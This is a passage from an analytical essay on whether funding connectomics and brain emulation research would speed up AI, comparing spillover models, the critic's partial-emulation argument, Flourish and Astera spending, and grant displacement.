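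The maps may also arrive too late. Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that such work would not be very relevant if AI transformed the world by around 2027, though his own timeline was closer to ten years. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, maps finished in the early 2030s could not influence the first AIs with that ability.

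The proposal covers five whole brains, cortex included, which is the most obvious objection to calling it a low-spillover project. Byrnes thinks more cortical maps would add little, since they mostly record what an animal has learned, but anyone who doubts that has reason to worry about publishing the maps openly. Marblestone and Payne also promise a wiring template for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips and training for students in brain-inspired AI engineering, which they count as benefits but a cautious funder would want to avoid.

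A project to map the human brain could leave out most of the cortex. Marblestone told Patel that one goal is to map the entire brains of several other mammals but only the steering part of a human brain. djbinder estimates that imaging a whole human brain with faster expansion microscopy would cost about $4 billion. If the steering part is under 10% of the brain, imaging only that part would cost less than $400 million by that estimate.

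### Cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem

The best evidence that these regions contain many specialised circuits comes from cell atlases, which sort neurons by the genes they use. According to *A global molecular code for birth order and neuronal identity in Drosophila*, recent atlases list more than 5,000 cell types in the mouse brain and more than 3,000 in the human brain. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that a team led by Macosko and Chen identified an estimated 90% of the cell populations in the mouse brain. The greatest variety was in the hypothalamus, the midbrain and two lower parts of the brainstem.

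Macosko's team expected this result and gave those regions priority when choosing cells to study. Sampling more cells from a region usually turns up more rare types, so this choice may have exaggerated the contrast. It probably does not explain the whole contrast, because other atlas teams found a similar pattern. Zeng, a researcher on another team, says in The Scientist's *A Cell-by-Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain* that the group had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex, but found that its organisation and cell types were "actually very different".

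Chen and Macosko describe the difference as two scaling laws. If N is the number of neurons in a region and K the number of cell types, then

K ∝ N^a

where a is below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. For illustration, suppose a is 0.2 in the cortex and 1.2 in the brainstem. A cortical region with ten times as many neurons as another would have only 1.6 times as many types, while a brainstem region with ten times as many neurons would have 16 times as many. Evolution can enlarge a cortex by repeating a design, but a new instinct may need new kinds of cell.

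Marblestone offered Patel a likely reason. An innate circuit has to connect correctly before the animal has learned anything, so its cells need distinctive molecules that determine which other cells they connect to. In the cortex, learning can adjust the connections later.

The cell counts support Byrnes's description of the steering regions as collections of specialised parts. They give weaker support to his claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because a region with few cell types could still have detailed innate wiring. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain into two subsystems, so their interpretation of the counts is not independent evidence, although the counts themselves are.

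The steering circuits may be more orderly than the number of cell types suggests. The University of Michigan's *How new discoveries about ‘ground plans’ for neurons could simplify brain, behavior research* describes how researchers sorted fruit fly neurons into roughly 200 ground plans. One plan links taste to stopping a behaviour. One of its circuits stops a fly eating something unpleasant, and another stops it mating when it tastes the wrong pheromone. If mammals have similar plans, researchers might not need to study thousands of groups of neurons separately. AI developers would also find it easier to borrow a few general designs than thousands of special cases.

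### How curiosity rewards make AI more capable

Reward design can make an AI system more capable as well as safer. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player scores no points until they have climbed ladders, avoided a skull and reached a key. DeepMind's early game-playing agent scored zero because its random moves almost never reached the key, so it had no reward to learn from.

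Suppose that reaching the key takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent choosing at random would need about 4^20, or 1.1 trillion, attempts. Developers can help by adding a reward for curiosity:

total reward = game points + β × prediction error

The prediction error measures how badly the agent predicted what it would see next, and β sets how much that error counts. The agent now gets a reward for each unfamiliar place it reaches, so it can learn the route one step at a time. At an average of four tries per step, it would need about 80 tries. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI used a similar curiosity reward to beat the average human score. Such a reward can turn a useless agent into a good one without improving the underlying learning algorithm.

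Curiosity can also fail if it simply rewards prediction error. A University of Oxford lecture handout describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent comes across a screen of random noise. The agent can never predict the noise, so this reward would keep it watching forever. Schmidhuber proposes rewarding improvement in prediction instead. If the agent's error in a new room falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and then to 0.5, it earns 0.4 and then 0.1. At the noise screen the error stays at 1.0, so the agent earns nothing and moves on.

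Brains presumably have ways of directing curiosity, and some might be worth copying. Byrnes concedes that a curiosity drive is plausibly essential for general intelligence. He thinks an AI might also need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology, because otherwise it could spend all its time finding patterns in clouds. The human brainstem seems to direct newborns' attention to faces and speech. Learning how it does this from a brain map could help someone build a more capable agent.

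Marblestone suspects that rewards matter much more than this. The summary of the interview with Patel calls reward functions the brain's "secret sauce", and Marblestone agreed with Patel that they may help explain how people learn so much from so little. If so, the circuits that Marblestone and Payne want to map for safety could also fix one of AI's main weaknesses. Marblestone thinks a company might attract investment by linking connectomics to AI.

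Byrnes disagrees, writing in a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that "a quite simple reward function" would be enough for an extremely capable but misaligned AI. He thinks people can do things that language models can't for reasons other than their rewards. He also thinks an agent needs innate curiosity mainly at the beginning of training, since it can later learn that seeking information is useful. Another commenter similarly argues that people learn to drive quickly largely because they have years of experience of the world, and because engineers designed cars and roads for them.

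The history of AI mostly supports Byrnes's view. Engineers invented useful curiosity rewards without a map of the hypothalamus, and they have made great progress with rewards that a computer can check, such as those for valid mathematical proofs. Mapping steering circuits would probably do little to speed up AI overall, but mapping those that direct curiosity and attention is likely to speed it up more than mapping those for swallowing or mating. A funder therefore could not treat every map of the brainstem as equally safe.

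### Instincts that depend on learning

Byrnes's two-part brain resembles the discredited triune brain theory, which held that evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. He agrees that the theory is wrong, but replies that he divides the brain by what regions do rather than when they evolved. Even the earliest vertebrates had both kinds of region, and fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body, alongside their innate circuits.

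The boundary between steering and learning regions is still not clean. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that steering regions can change with experience, for example when an animal goes through puberty, gains fat or becomes dominant. Researchers also disagree about the learning regions. Barabási and a colleague at Harvard propose that genes hardwire most circuits and that experience mainly refines or stabilises them. If that is true of the cortex, a cortical map would contain more wiring that evolved, and less that came from one animal's experience, than Byrnes assumes, and AI developers might learn more from it.

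A more serious difficulty is that drives often depend on what an animal has learned. A person can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but the genome cannot contain a circuit that recognises scientists. Byrnes proposes that the brain connects instincts to learned ideas through predictors he calls Thought Assessors.

Marblestone explained the idea to Patel with the example of a spider. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles toward them. A predictor elsewhere in the brain learns which thoughts and sights usually come just before a flinch. It can use anything the cortex has learned, so eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to set off the flinch, without the hypothalamus having to process the sentence.

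If this is how human kindness works, a map of the hypothalamus would show only part of it. Byrnes expects to find most of these predictors in the striatum and nearby structures, which belong to the learning regions. The article in Asterisk gives a well-studied example from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises until its own song matches. Some of its dopamine neurons signal how closely each note matches the memory, but these error signals weaken when it sings to a potential mate. A map of only the neurons that deliver the reward would miss the memorised song that determines when they fire.

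In the forum debate with Byrnes, the critic of emulation research agrees that reward design is probably safe to work on because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, but thinks it is unlikely to solve alignment for much the same reason. If researchers have to understand the learner to understand its values, they will eventually need the knowledge that Byrnes wants to delay.

Byrnes's plan could still work if researchers can understand the connections between the two systems without understanding the learning algorithm. The fly connectome offers some hope that they can. According to Asterisk, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. This wiring suggests that flies have many separate training signals and shows where each one goes, but it doesn't show how the receiving cells learn from them.

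## Whether the components can be kept apart

Byrnes wants researchers to map the steering circuits and leave the cortex's learning algorithm alone. That plan works best if maps and theories affect AI independently. But a map might be nearly useless to AI developers today and very useful once someone works out how the cortex learns. The effect of scanning on AI would then depend on other people's work, which the funders of the scans don't control.

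### Contributions that add and contributions that multiply

Two simple models show why this matters. Let M be how much of the useful mapping of the brain researchers have done, and T how far they have got with a theory of learning, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let S be the number of days by which this work brings capable AI forward. If the contributions add, then for example

S = 5M + 10T

and if they multiply,

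S = 20 × M × T

The table shows how much sooner AI would arrive if a scanning programme raised M from 0.2 to 0.6. The numbers are invented.

| State of theory | If contributions add | If contributions multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Early (T = 0.05) | 2 days | 0.4 days |
| Well developed (T = 0.8) | 2 days | 6.4 days |

In the multiplicative model, a funder who looks only at the present sees a spillover of 0.4 days. If someone else publishes a good theory ten years later, the spillover to AI developers from the same maps rises sixteenfold, to 6.4 days, and nobody can withdraw the maps. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a theory raises the expected spillover to one day (0.1 × 6.4 + 0.9 × 0.4), and almost two-thirds of that comes from the case where the theory is published.

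Multiplication also means that no component has a spillover of its own. Suppose M rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and T from 0.05 to 0.8, so that AI arrives 9.4 days sooner. Without the scanning, 6.4 of those days would be lost, and without the theory, 9 would be. These losses add up to more than 9.4 days because most of the gain required both components.

Real research probably lies somewhere between the models. The MICrONS map has been public for about five years with no visible effect on AI. This is expected under the multiplicative model while theory is poor, but it would also be expected if maps were no use to AI. A strictly multiplicative model can't be right, because it makes theory worthless without maps, and engineers developed backpropagation and the transformer with little help from brain data. Components can also replace one another. If a team could find the same learning rule from either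 molecular maps or long recordings, finding it from one would make the other unnecessary.

The amount of existing data matters as much as the choice of model. If earlier studies of the cortex have brought M to 0.95, raising it to 1 adds only 20 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.8 days, even when theory is well developed. Byrnes could therefore accept that the effects of maps and theories multiply and still consider new maps of the cortex nearly harmless.

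### Partial emulations on the way to a whole one

The critic of emulation research who debated Byrnes published a broader argument in a 2026 essay. It concerns partial brain emulation, which means a working model of some part or aspect of a brain, or the knowledge needed to make one. A partial emulation doesn't have to speak or think. A simulation of one neuron that stayed accurate over a long period would count. The critic argues that emulation research does harm by default, from four premises:

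1. Researchers cannot reach a whole emulation without making partial ones first.
2. A partial emulation that is well advanced will contain some of what makes human brains powerful.
3. AI developers can take it over and build on it.
4. Most emulation projects will stop partway.

On this view, an emulation project does harm until it is almost finished, and then does a great deal of good, because a faithful copy of a person could improve its own abilities and help protect humanity from dangerous AI. The critic thinks AI safety research has followed the same pattern. Researchers who wanted to make AI safe had to study how powerful AI might work, and the critic believes they sped up its development without learning how to control it.

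Partial results will almost certainly come before a full emulation. Brain areas differ in how deep they are, cell types in how common they are, and processes in how long they take, from milliseconds to days. Researchers will master the easy parts long before the hard ones. A full emulation could arrive all at once only if a project collected nothing useful until near its end and then collected everything.

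The critic also uses "partial emulation" for the tools and methods that make partial emulations possible, which weakens the argument. A faster microscope is a step toward a partial emulation, but it contains nothing that makes a brain powerful. The critic can easily show that partial emulations come first by using the broad meaning, but the claim that they are powerful depends on the narrow meaning.

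The best support for that claim comes from the reason people want emulations. Anyone who expects an emulated person to protect the world from AI must believe that a human brain can do something important that existing AI cannot. A successful project would put that ability into a computer, and the critic expects this to happen some time before the emulation is complete.

It is uncertain how long before completion an emulation project would become useful for AI. If a brain's performance is the product of four components, an emulation with each component half right has about 6% of full performance. With each component 90% right, it has about 66%. A project could therefore have little to offer AI developers until quite late.

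AI developers might not have to wait, because they can replace the weak components with engineering. If they take only the half-right learning rule and supply the other three components at 0.9 from existing AI, the product rises to 36%, almost six times as high. They also don't care whether the result resembles a person. *WBE and DRL* calls emulation, in some ways, the least efficient route to artificial general intelligence and looks for useful approaches that copy less of the brain.

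There is less evidence that this happens in practice. Yu and colleagues built an AI system from a fly larva's connectome as soon as they had one, but the wiring itself seems to have contributed little. The critic agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but says this is because neuroscience has not progressed far enough to have many useful ideas to pass on. That may be right, but it means the argument can't be tested against history.

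The prediction that most projects will stop partway rests on the claim that a successful copy must share human values as well as human intelligence. The critic sees no reason why a project that achieved one would automatically achieve the other. A team that ran out of money would more likely be left with something capable than with something both capable and kind.

But a project that stops early enough does no harm. Imagine 100 emulation projects, of which 70 fail before producing anything useful to AI, 28 stop after producing a powerful partial emulation, and two finish. The two that finish also produce partial emulations along the way, so 30 projects do harm and two do good. Funding them would be worthwhile only if a finished emulation did more than 15 times as much good as a partial one did harm. If emulation were so hard that 98 projects failed early and two finished, a finished emulation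 would only have to do more good than a partial one did harm. The critic accepts something like this for ordinary neuroscience, which seems fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon because it isn't trying to assemble all the pieces.

A supporter of emulation replied that a sensible project would begin with flies, mice and small primates, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. The critic worried that someone else could make the emulated mouse's cortex many times larger and train it with ordinary AI methods. That would work only if the enlarged cortex could learn, so a mouse emulation with fixed synapses would be much less dangerous than one with working learning rules.

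The supporter also thought the question was moot because AI companies are already making rapid progress without help from brain research. On this view, emulation research will hardly matter unless governments stop those companies, and if they do, nobody will be left to use the results. The critic doubted that a ban would stop everyone, since small groups could still look for new algorithms, and emulation research would give them a legitimate way to do it.

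### Emulation without understanding or learning

Some supporters hope to avoid dangerous partial emulations by copying the brain without trying to understand it. In the extreme case, a machine would record the position of every atom in a brain and a computer would simulate them all. If the simulation failed, the project would close and publish nothing. The critic accepts that this is logically possible but thinks no real project could stick to it. People who say emulation is feasible usually propose shortcuts, such as simplifying the neurons or testing a model on a small piece of tissue first, and each of these requires some understanding of the brain.

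Byrnes is also sceptical of copying the brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes associates the more hopeful view with the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher known as Davidad. If Byrnes and the critic are right, the founders of an emulation project cannot promise to leave theory out, even if they intend to.

Researchers with a complete copy of a brain would not necessarily understand how it works. The supporter pointed out that AI researchers can already read every number inside a language model and still don't know how it produces intelligent behaviour. The critic could answer that developers don't need an explanation if they can run the copy. Tools good enough to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, and a developer could try training that copy as part of an AI system.

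Another proposal is to emulate only fast electrical activity. Its supporters argue that chemical signals are too slow to perform the important computations in a large brain, so a model could reproduce a person's thinking without the molecular processes behind learning. This would separate forward dynamics from learning rules. But an emulation that couldn't learn would stop matching the person within minutes, so the critic concludes that the project would avoid the danger by giving up most of the benefit.

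That objection applies mainly to people who want emulated researchers. An electrical model could still help neuroscientists study perception or epilepsy, and it would meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation. The critic accepts that such a model might be useful and fairly easy to make. Leaving out learning looks like the most promising way to divide the work to limit spillover, provided the funder is satisfied with a brain that doesn't learn.

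Machine learning could fill gaps in the data. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest starting with small animals such as roundworms and larval zebrafish, in which researchers can measure both the structure and the activity of most neurons. They would train a model to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, then apply it to larger brains that nobody can record in full. They cite a 2021 finding by Holler and colleagues that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

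The critic worries that, where such measurements are unavailable, modellers could adjust the unknown parts until the whole system performed well. Good performance is much easier to measure than humanness, so training might produce a way of learning that works but has nothing to do with how people learn. Such a system could resemble a person at first and become less human as it gained experience. AI developers would also learn from it how to turn an incomplete brain model into a capable machine.

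The danger depends on the training target. Fitting a model to measured synapses tends to make it more like the biology, while rewarding it for success at a task tends to make it more useful. Researchers have already trained a fly model on a task. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues used this method to set the unknown parameters of a model of the fly's visual system. A funder could in principle allow fitting to measurements and forbid training on tasks, but the less data a project has, the more tempting it will be to train for performance.

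The same problem arises if researchers model one small unit of cortex in detail and copy it throughout the brain. That would save an enormous amount of work, but developers of brain-inspired AI would also want a compact, reusable model of cortex.

### Whether connectomics is an exception

Byrnes partly agrees with the critic. If he knew only that a project was emulation research, he would tentatively guess that it would do net harm. He also agrees that a project able to produce a true human emulation would create dangerous capabilities first. But he objects to treating everything that contributes to emulation alike, and would rather ask what a particular project measures and what people could learn from it.

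The critic concedes that the essay doesn't settle the case of scanning alone. Its argument is designed to work without identifying the dangerous component, since a project that finishes a human emulation must have found that component, whichever it is. The argument therefore has little bearing on a project that only makes maps, because maps alone would never produce an emulation. The critic is slightly inclined to believe that connectomics could do more good than harm, but also thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

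Byrnes answers that people have already published most of what the critic fears. In terms of the multiplicative model, he thinks M is already close to 1 for the cortex but far from 1 for the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), he still regards the cortex's learning algorithm as the "secret sauce" of human intelligence, but he thinks a map mostly records what an animal has learned using that algorithm.

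Byrnes also has a rule for deciding which discoveries are worth the risk. If a discovery is necessary for building AGI, someone will make it before AGI arrives, so a safety researcher who publishes it early gains little and speeds up AI. He puts learning algorithms in this group. Perhaps nobody will make a discovery that is needed only to make AGI safe without a deliberate effort, and he puts the design of human-like rewards in this second group.

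The rule is useful because it allows a component to have some spillover. Byrnes admits that even his preferred connectomics project might speed up AI a little. But applying the rule requires knowing in advance what AGI needs, and the critic doubts that people can judge this reliably. Researchers and funders have often said that a small acceleration was worth a large gain in safety, and the critic thinks they were often wrong. The critic compares a funder to a used-car buyer who knows the lot probably has a good car but can't tell which one, and so should shop elsewhere.

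Byrnes thinks this is too cautious, and that funders should accept some acceleration if the benefits are large enough. The critic thinks AGI is probably more than 20 years away and hopes that governments and social pressure can delay it further, so even a small loss of time matters. Byrnes expects AGI sooner and sees little chance of stopping basic AI research everywhere. Yet he imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or after 2050 if funding is poor, so his plan also assumes that AGI will take longer than many forecasters now expect.

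### What Flourish and Astera pay for

Two well-funded organisations are trying to build brain-inspired AI, and their budgets show which brain research they expect to be useful. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish raised the $500 million in June at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and that Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of it. The neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and a former Amazon executive, Rob Williams, founded the company in 2025.

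Flourish wants to make AI that uses much less power than language models do. It estimates that a graphics card in a data centre uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut this more than tenfold. It plans to buy electron microscopes for its own neuroscience laboratory and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that run through the layers of the cortex and may be its repeating units. One of its neuroscientists has described collecting data at several scales, from the smallest structures upward, to help discover the brain's core algorithm.

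The Astera Institute is a non-profit funded by Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for work on how the brain recognises faces. Two months later, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced more than $1 billion over the next decade for AI research under George, who came from Google DeepMind.

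Astera says Tsao's programme will test the hypothesis that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic elements and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words and grammar. Researchers will first record many neurons in varied situations to look for the elements, then stimulate neurons in new combinations and see whether the animal perceives what the theory predicts. This is a stronger test than checking whether a model matches recordings, because many wrong models can match them.

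According to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, Astera's neuroscientists plan to start by fitting mice with small brain-computer interfaces and recording them while they do simple tasks such as finding their way through a maze. They then plan to turn the findings into code for a new kind of AI. The resulting AI systems should suggest new experiments, and the institute hopes to extend the work to monkeys and people.

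| Component | Flourish | Astera |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Electron microscopes for studying cortical columns | An atlas of what each brain region represents and how regions connect |
| Recording | Data at several scales | Large recordings, with tools to read and stimulate single neurons |
| Simulation engineering | Talks with a chipmaker about a processor for its AI model | Models built from large recordings |
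| Theory | The brain's core algorithm | How the brain forms and combines symbols, and learns from little data |

Both organisations treat scanning and recording as ways to reach a theory, and the theory as a way to build AI, as one would expect if the value of each component depends on the others. A laboratory that thought a map or a recording was valuable by itself could save a lot of money by skipping the rest. Neither organisation has made a faithful simulation of a particular brain its main aim, which fits the evidence that an AI developer has little use for one.

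Flourish's microscopes are some evidence against Byrnes's view that researchers already have most of the useful data on the cortex. The MICrONS map is free to download and contains many cortical columns, yet the company wants to collect more data. But it may want data that its competitors don't have, or maps and recordings from the same animals. The microscopes also need not be a large investment, since ten at $5 million each would cost a tenth of what the company raised.

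Demand also seems to be for particular kinds of scanning. A company looking for a repeating algorithm needs small, detailed samples of cortex. It has much less reason to buy the whole-brain maps that emulation requires, or the maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem that Byrnes wants. Astera's interests are wider, since its *Neuro* includes questions about how the self acquires motivations, and its AI division wants to learn from both the small-scale and large-scale structure of the cortex.

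None of this spending shows that brain research will improve AI. Investors can reasonably back a company that will probably fail. A 2% chance that Flourish becomes worth $125 billion would justify its $2.5 billion valuation, ignoring later share sales and the wait for a return. McCaleb's commitment is even weaker evidence of the odds, because a philanthropist doesn't need a return. Before they began working together, he and George both doubted that larger transformers would lead to AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Forbes that he expects AGI to need many medium-sized breakthroughs rather than one sweeping new idea.

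McCaleb says that Vicarious, an earlier company of George's that worked on brain-inspired AI, broke CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after learning from about as few examples as a person would need. The result is impressive, but the task was narrow, and the leading AI systems developed in a different direction. Neither Flourish nor Astera has yet shown that a new finding about the brain improves a competitive AI system. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and Astera calls its central idea a hypothesis.

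Astera's neuroscience budget averages $60 million a year, or 3% to 6% of what djbinder thinks the world spends on relevant neuroscience. The full $600 million would bring AI forward by about five days, according to djbinder's central formula. The formula treats all neuroscience alike, so it probably understates the effect of a programme that works closely with AI developers. But if AI can replace human AI researchers within a few years, much of the money will arrive too late to have any effect.

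Astera could also affect the spillover from research it doesn't fund. It promises to share its data, code and methods, so anyone with a brain map could combine the map with a theory that Tsao's group published. Flourish, a private company, could keep a discovery to itself, at least for a while.

The critic concludes from this that if Flourish or Astera discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into powerful AI, it might make sense to race to finish a human emulation, because the project would have few dangerous secrets left to reveal. That follows if the algorithms are enough by themselves to build powerful AI. But if developers also needed detailed maps of the brain to make the algorithms work, the race would supply those maps when they were most useful to them.

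## Proposals to fund only the low-spillover components

Several people have proposed funding only the safer parts of emulation research. Most of them did so in a sentence or two during an online discussion, and none worked out how a funder would carry it out.

### What Dai, Mennen and Byrnes suggested

In comments on the Singularity Institute's 2011 workshop report, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised the idea of funding only the topics within emulation research that contribute least to neuromorphic AI. This was a way to favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, one of the strategies Dai thought the workshop pointed to. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI, and expected emulation to offer more work without that drawback. Dai called this a naive guess, admitted to knowing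 much less about emulation, and didn't name any topics.

Mennen, who thought brain-inspired AI would gain more from neuron models than from scans, suggested it might make sense to improve scanning but not neuron models. Emulation needs both, so this plan postpones the modelling or leaves it to someone else.

Byrnes also favours scanning and recommends particular organisations, but his reason is that a map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned. The difference matters to a funder because Mennen's reason for thinking scans safe would no longer hold if there were a good neuron model, while Byrnes's still would. A programme that scanned only cortex would also do much less for Byrnes's aims, since the circuits he most wants mapped are elsewhere.

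### Finishing the scans before the models

Byrnes has another reason to want human connectomes early. He has long doubted that emulation could arrive before brain-inspired AI, because anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it can build brain-inspired AI with less work. If complete human connectomes were already available when researchers reached that understanding, he thinks the two technologies might arrive at nearly the same time. With good secrecy and some luck, emulations might then be the only human-level AI for a few years.

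He also lists reasons why emulation could still take years longer. AI developers could fill the gaps in a theory with parts of their own design, while emulation researchers would have to wait until the brain's actual parts were understood. A computer might also run the brain's algorithms best in a format quite unlike the biological one, and researchers would then have to translate a person's memories into it without losing any.

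The timeline for a human connectome is another problem. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for one in the 2030s. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the fruit fly map replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. Byrnes's more recent guess for a human connectome is 2040 or later.

Other people discussed the same plan in an online exchange when the Singularity Institute still had that name. One participant suggested advancing imaging fast enough that good scans would exist by the time neuron models became usable, so that nobody would be tempted to build a crude emulation from poor scans. Another agreed that imaging was the most attractive of the technologies to speed up, but would not have sped up any of them. This participant argued that better imaging would be available to careful and reckless projects alike, and saw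 no likely way for emulation to come first unless developers were willing to make large sacrifices to hold back. The first participant replied that careful projects would gain more, since they are the ones that need accurate scans.

How much a scanning grant would speed up emulation depends on which technology arrives last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready:

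T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

In the model, serious research on scanning starts at a random date within 30 years and typically takes about a decade. Neuroscience research starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more because nobody knows how hard it is to turn a scan into a working brain model. The date when adequate hardware becomes available depends on the level of detail needed, the future price of computing and a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion.

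| Last technology to arrive | Main model | With other data on computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% |

Finishing the scanning work a year early would speed up emulation only in the scenarios where scanning is finished last, and by at most a year. The average gain is therefore at most 8% of a year, or about one month, and two months with the other data. Finishing the neuroscience a year early could gain four to six months. On these figures, scanning, the component that Mennen and Byrnes want to fund, would speed up emulation the least.

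Sandberg says the percentages mostly reflect his own guesses, so this is weak evidence. He also sorts the work differently, counting tracing software and laboratory experiments as neuroscience, so a funder who pays for better tracing along with the microscopes would help in more than 8% of the scenarios. Hardware also looks less likely to arrive last than it did in 2014, if djbinder is right that 20,000 AI chips of an existing type could run a human brain.

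The order in which the technologies arrive also affects how much warning people get, a point that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* attributes to Bostrom. If hardware arrives last, researchers can emulate small animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience arrives last, Sandberg thinks a breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation at once. The economist Robin Hanson similarly expects scanning to improve gradually but thinks neuron models might improve in a burst of insight.

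Finishing the scans first makes a sudden transition more likely, because nobody would later need to start a huge, visible project to slice up brains. Such a project might give governments time to negotiate.

### What the policy needs in order to work

A grant restricted to one component keeps spillover low only if the funder has ranked the components correctly. Ranking by component may be too coarse, since the same microscope can map visual cortex or the brainstem. A funder also needs to compare a project's benefit with how much time it would cut from AI development. Dai suggested choosing whatever contributes least to AI, but that could mean funding a slightly better diamond knife, which might contribute almost nothing to emulation either.

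These proposals also depend on the components staying separate. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder divides emulation into two largely independent technical problems: scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model. If that is right, a team can scan a brain without trying to model it, though someone could still combine the scan with modeling work later.

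Even if a funder ranks the components perfectly, these proposals depend on two other conditions. The grant has to add to what other funders would have spent on the same work, and the funder needs some control over what the project publishes.

### How a scanning grant can pay for theory

The numbers in this example are invented. A science agency spends $20 million a year on neuroscience, with $12 million for scanning and $8 million for theory. A foundation that worries about AI then gives $10 million a year that recipients may spend only on scanning. Each $1 million of scanning brings AI forward by 0.01 days, and each $1 million of theory by 0.1 days. The agency sees that scanning now has more money and reconsiders its own budget.

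| What the agency does | Change in scanning | Change in theory | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | +$10 million | None | 0.10 days sooner |
| Moves $1 million from scanning to theory | +$9 million | +$1 million | 0.19 days sooner |
| Moves $4 million from scanning to theory | +$6 million | +$4 million | 0.46 days sooner |
| Moves $2 million from theory to scanning | +$12 million | −$2 million | 0.08 days later |

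The recipients obey the foundation's condition in every row. In the third row, though, the restriction has no effect, because the two funders together spend $18 million on scanning and $12 million on theory, the same 60:40 split the agency used before. The foundation could have given the agency $10 million with no conditions and got the same result.

If d is the share of the grant that ends up paying for theory, and theory has r times as much spillover per dollar as scanning, the actual spillover is

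1 + d(r − 1)

times what the foundation intended. With r at 10, the spillover nearly doubles when only a tenth of the money shifts. A funder who thinks theory is far more dangerous than scanning therefore has the most reason to restrict a grant, but also the most to lose from a small shift.

The last row shows that the shift can also go the other way. New microscopes might make scanning so productive that the agency moves money from theory to scanning.

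Astera could plausibly respond like the agency in the third row. Its neuroscience programme includes both a brain atlas and theory, so if an outside donor paid for the atlas, Astera could spend the savings on theory. Similarly, if a free published map met Flourish's needs, Flourish could hire theorists instead of buying microscopes.

Public money might also replace private money. Someone who helped with Marblestone and Payne's proposal to map five brains says a White House document on funding priorities has cited it. If Congress paid for those maps, a foundation that had planned to fund them would add little by doing so.

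Displacement should be smallest for work that few others want to fund. Byrnes says that almost all the best algorithm-minded researchers study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where they connect directly to these learning regions. A grant to map the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits behind social instincts would therefore probably free up less of other funders' money than a grant to map visual cortex.

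### E11 Bio and Eon Systems

Byrnes recommends two organisations that a funder could support today. One is E11 Bio, a non-profit in Alameda, California, that is developing protein barcodes and depends on grants and donations. E11 doesn't build brain simulations, so a grant to it is unlikely to end up paying for simulation or theory.

E11's technology makes the ranking harder. Byrnes counts its molecular labels as an advantage for studying the hypothalamus, but the same labels on cortex might help someone work out a learning rule. A funder could ask E11 to map only steering regions with its money. But once E11 had published its cheaper methods, the funder could not stop other laboratories from using them on cortex.

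Eon Systems, in San Francisco, is a public benefit corporation, a company that can take money from investors but commits to a public purpose. Its founder has experience building high-speed microscopes, and Byrnes found its staff far more optimistic than anyone else about how soon they could map a human brain. He describes Eon as having two parallel projects, measuring a connectome and simulating it.

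*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint on the ethics of digital minds, describes a March 2026 demonstration by Eon in which a simulation based on the connectome of a whole fly brain controlled a simulated body. Eon has named the mouse and the human as its next targets.

A scanning grant to Eon would be hard to restrict to scanning. Suppose the company planned to spend $5 million of its own money on scanning and $5 million on simulation, and a donor gave it another $5 million for scanning. Eon could move its own scanning money to simulation, and its accounts would still show that the donor's money had paid for microscopes. The donor could ask for proof that total spending on scanning had risen by the full amount of the grant. Some government grants already carry this kind of condition.

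Byrnes supports Eon anyway. He expects its simulation project to run into trouble, but thinks outsiders can check its microscopy and sample preparation plans one technical question at a time. On that view, funding Eon is safe partly because the simulation project won't work, which is an uncomfortable assumption for a donor to rely on.

A better defence is that Eon's simulations may have little spillover even if they succeed, unless Eon adds realistic learning rules or trains a mouse model to perform useful tasks.

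### Keeping the results secret

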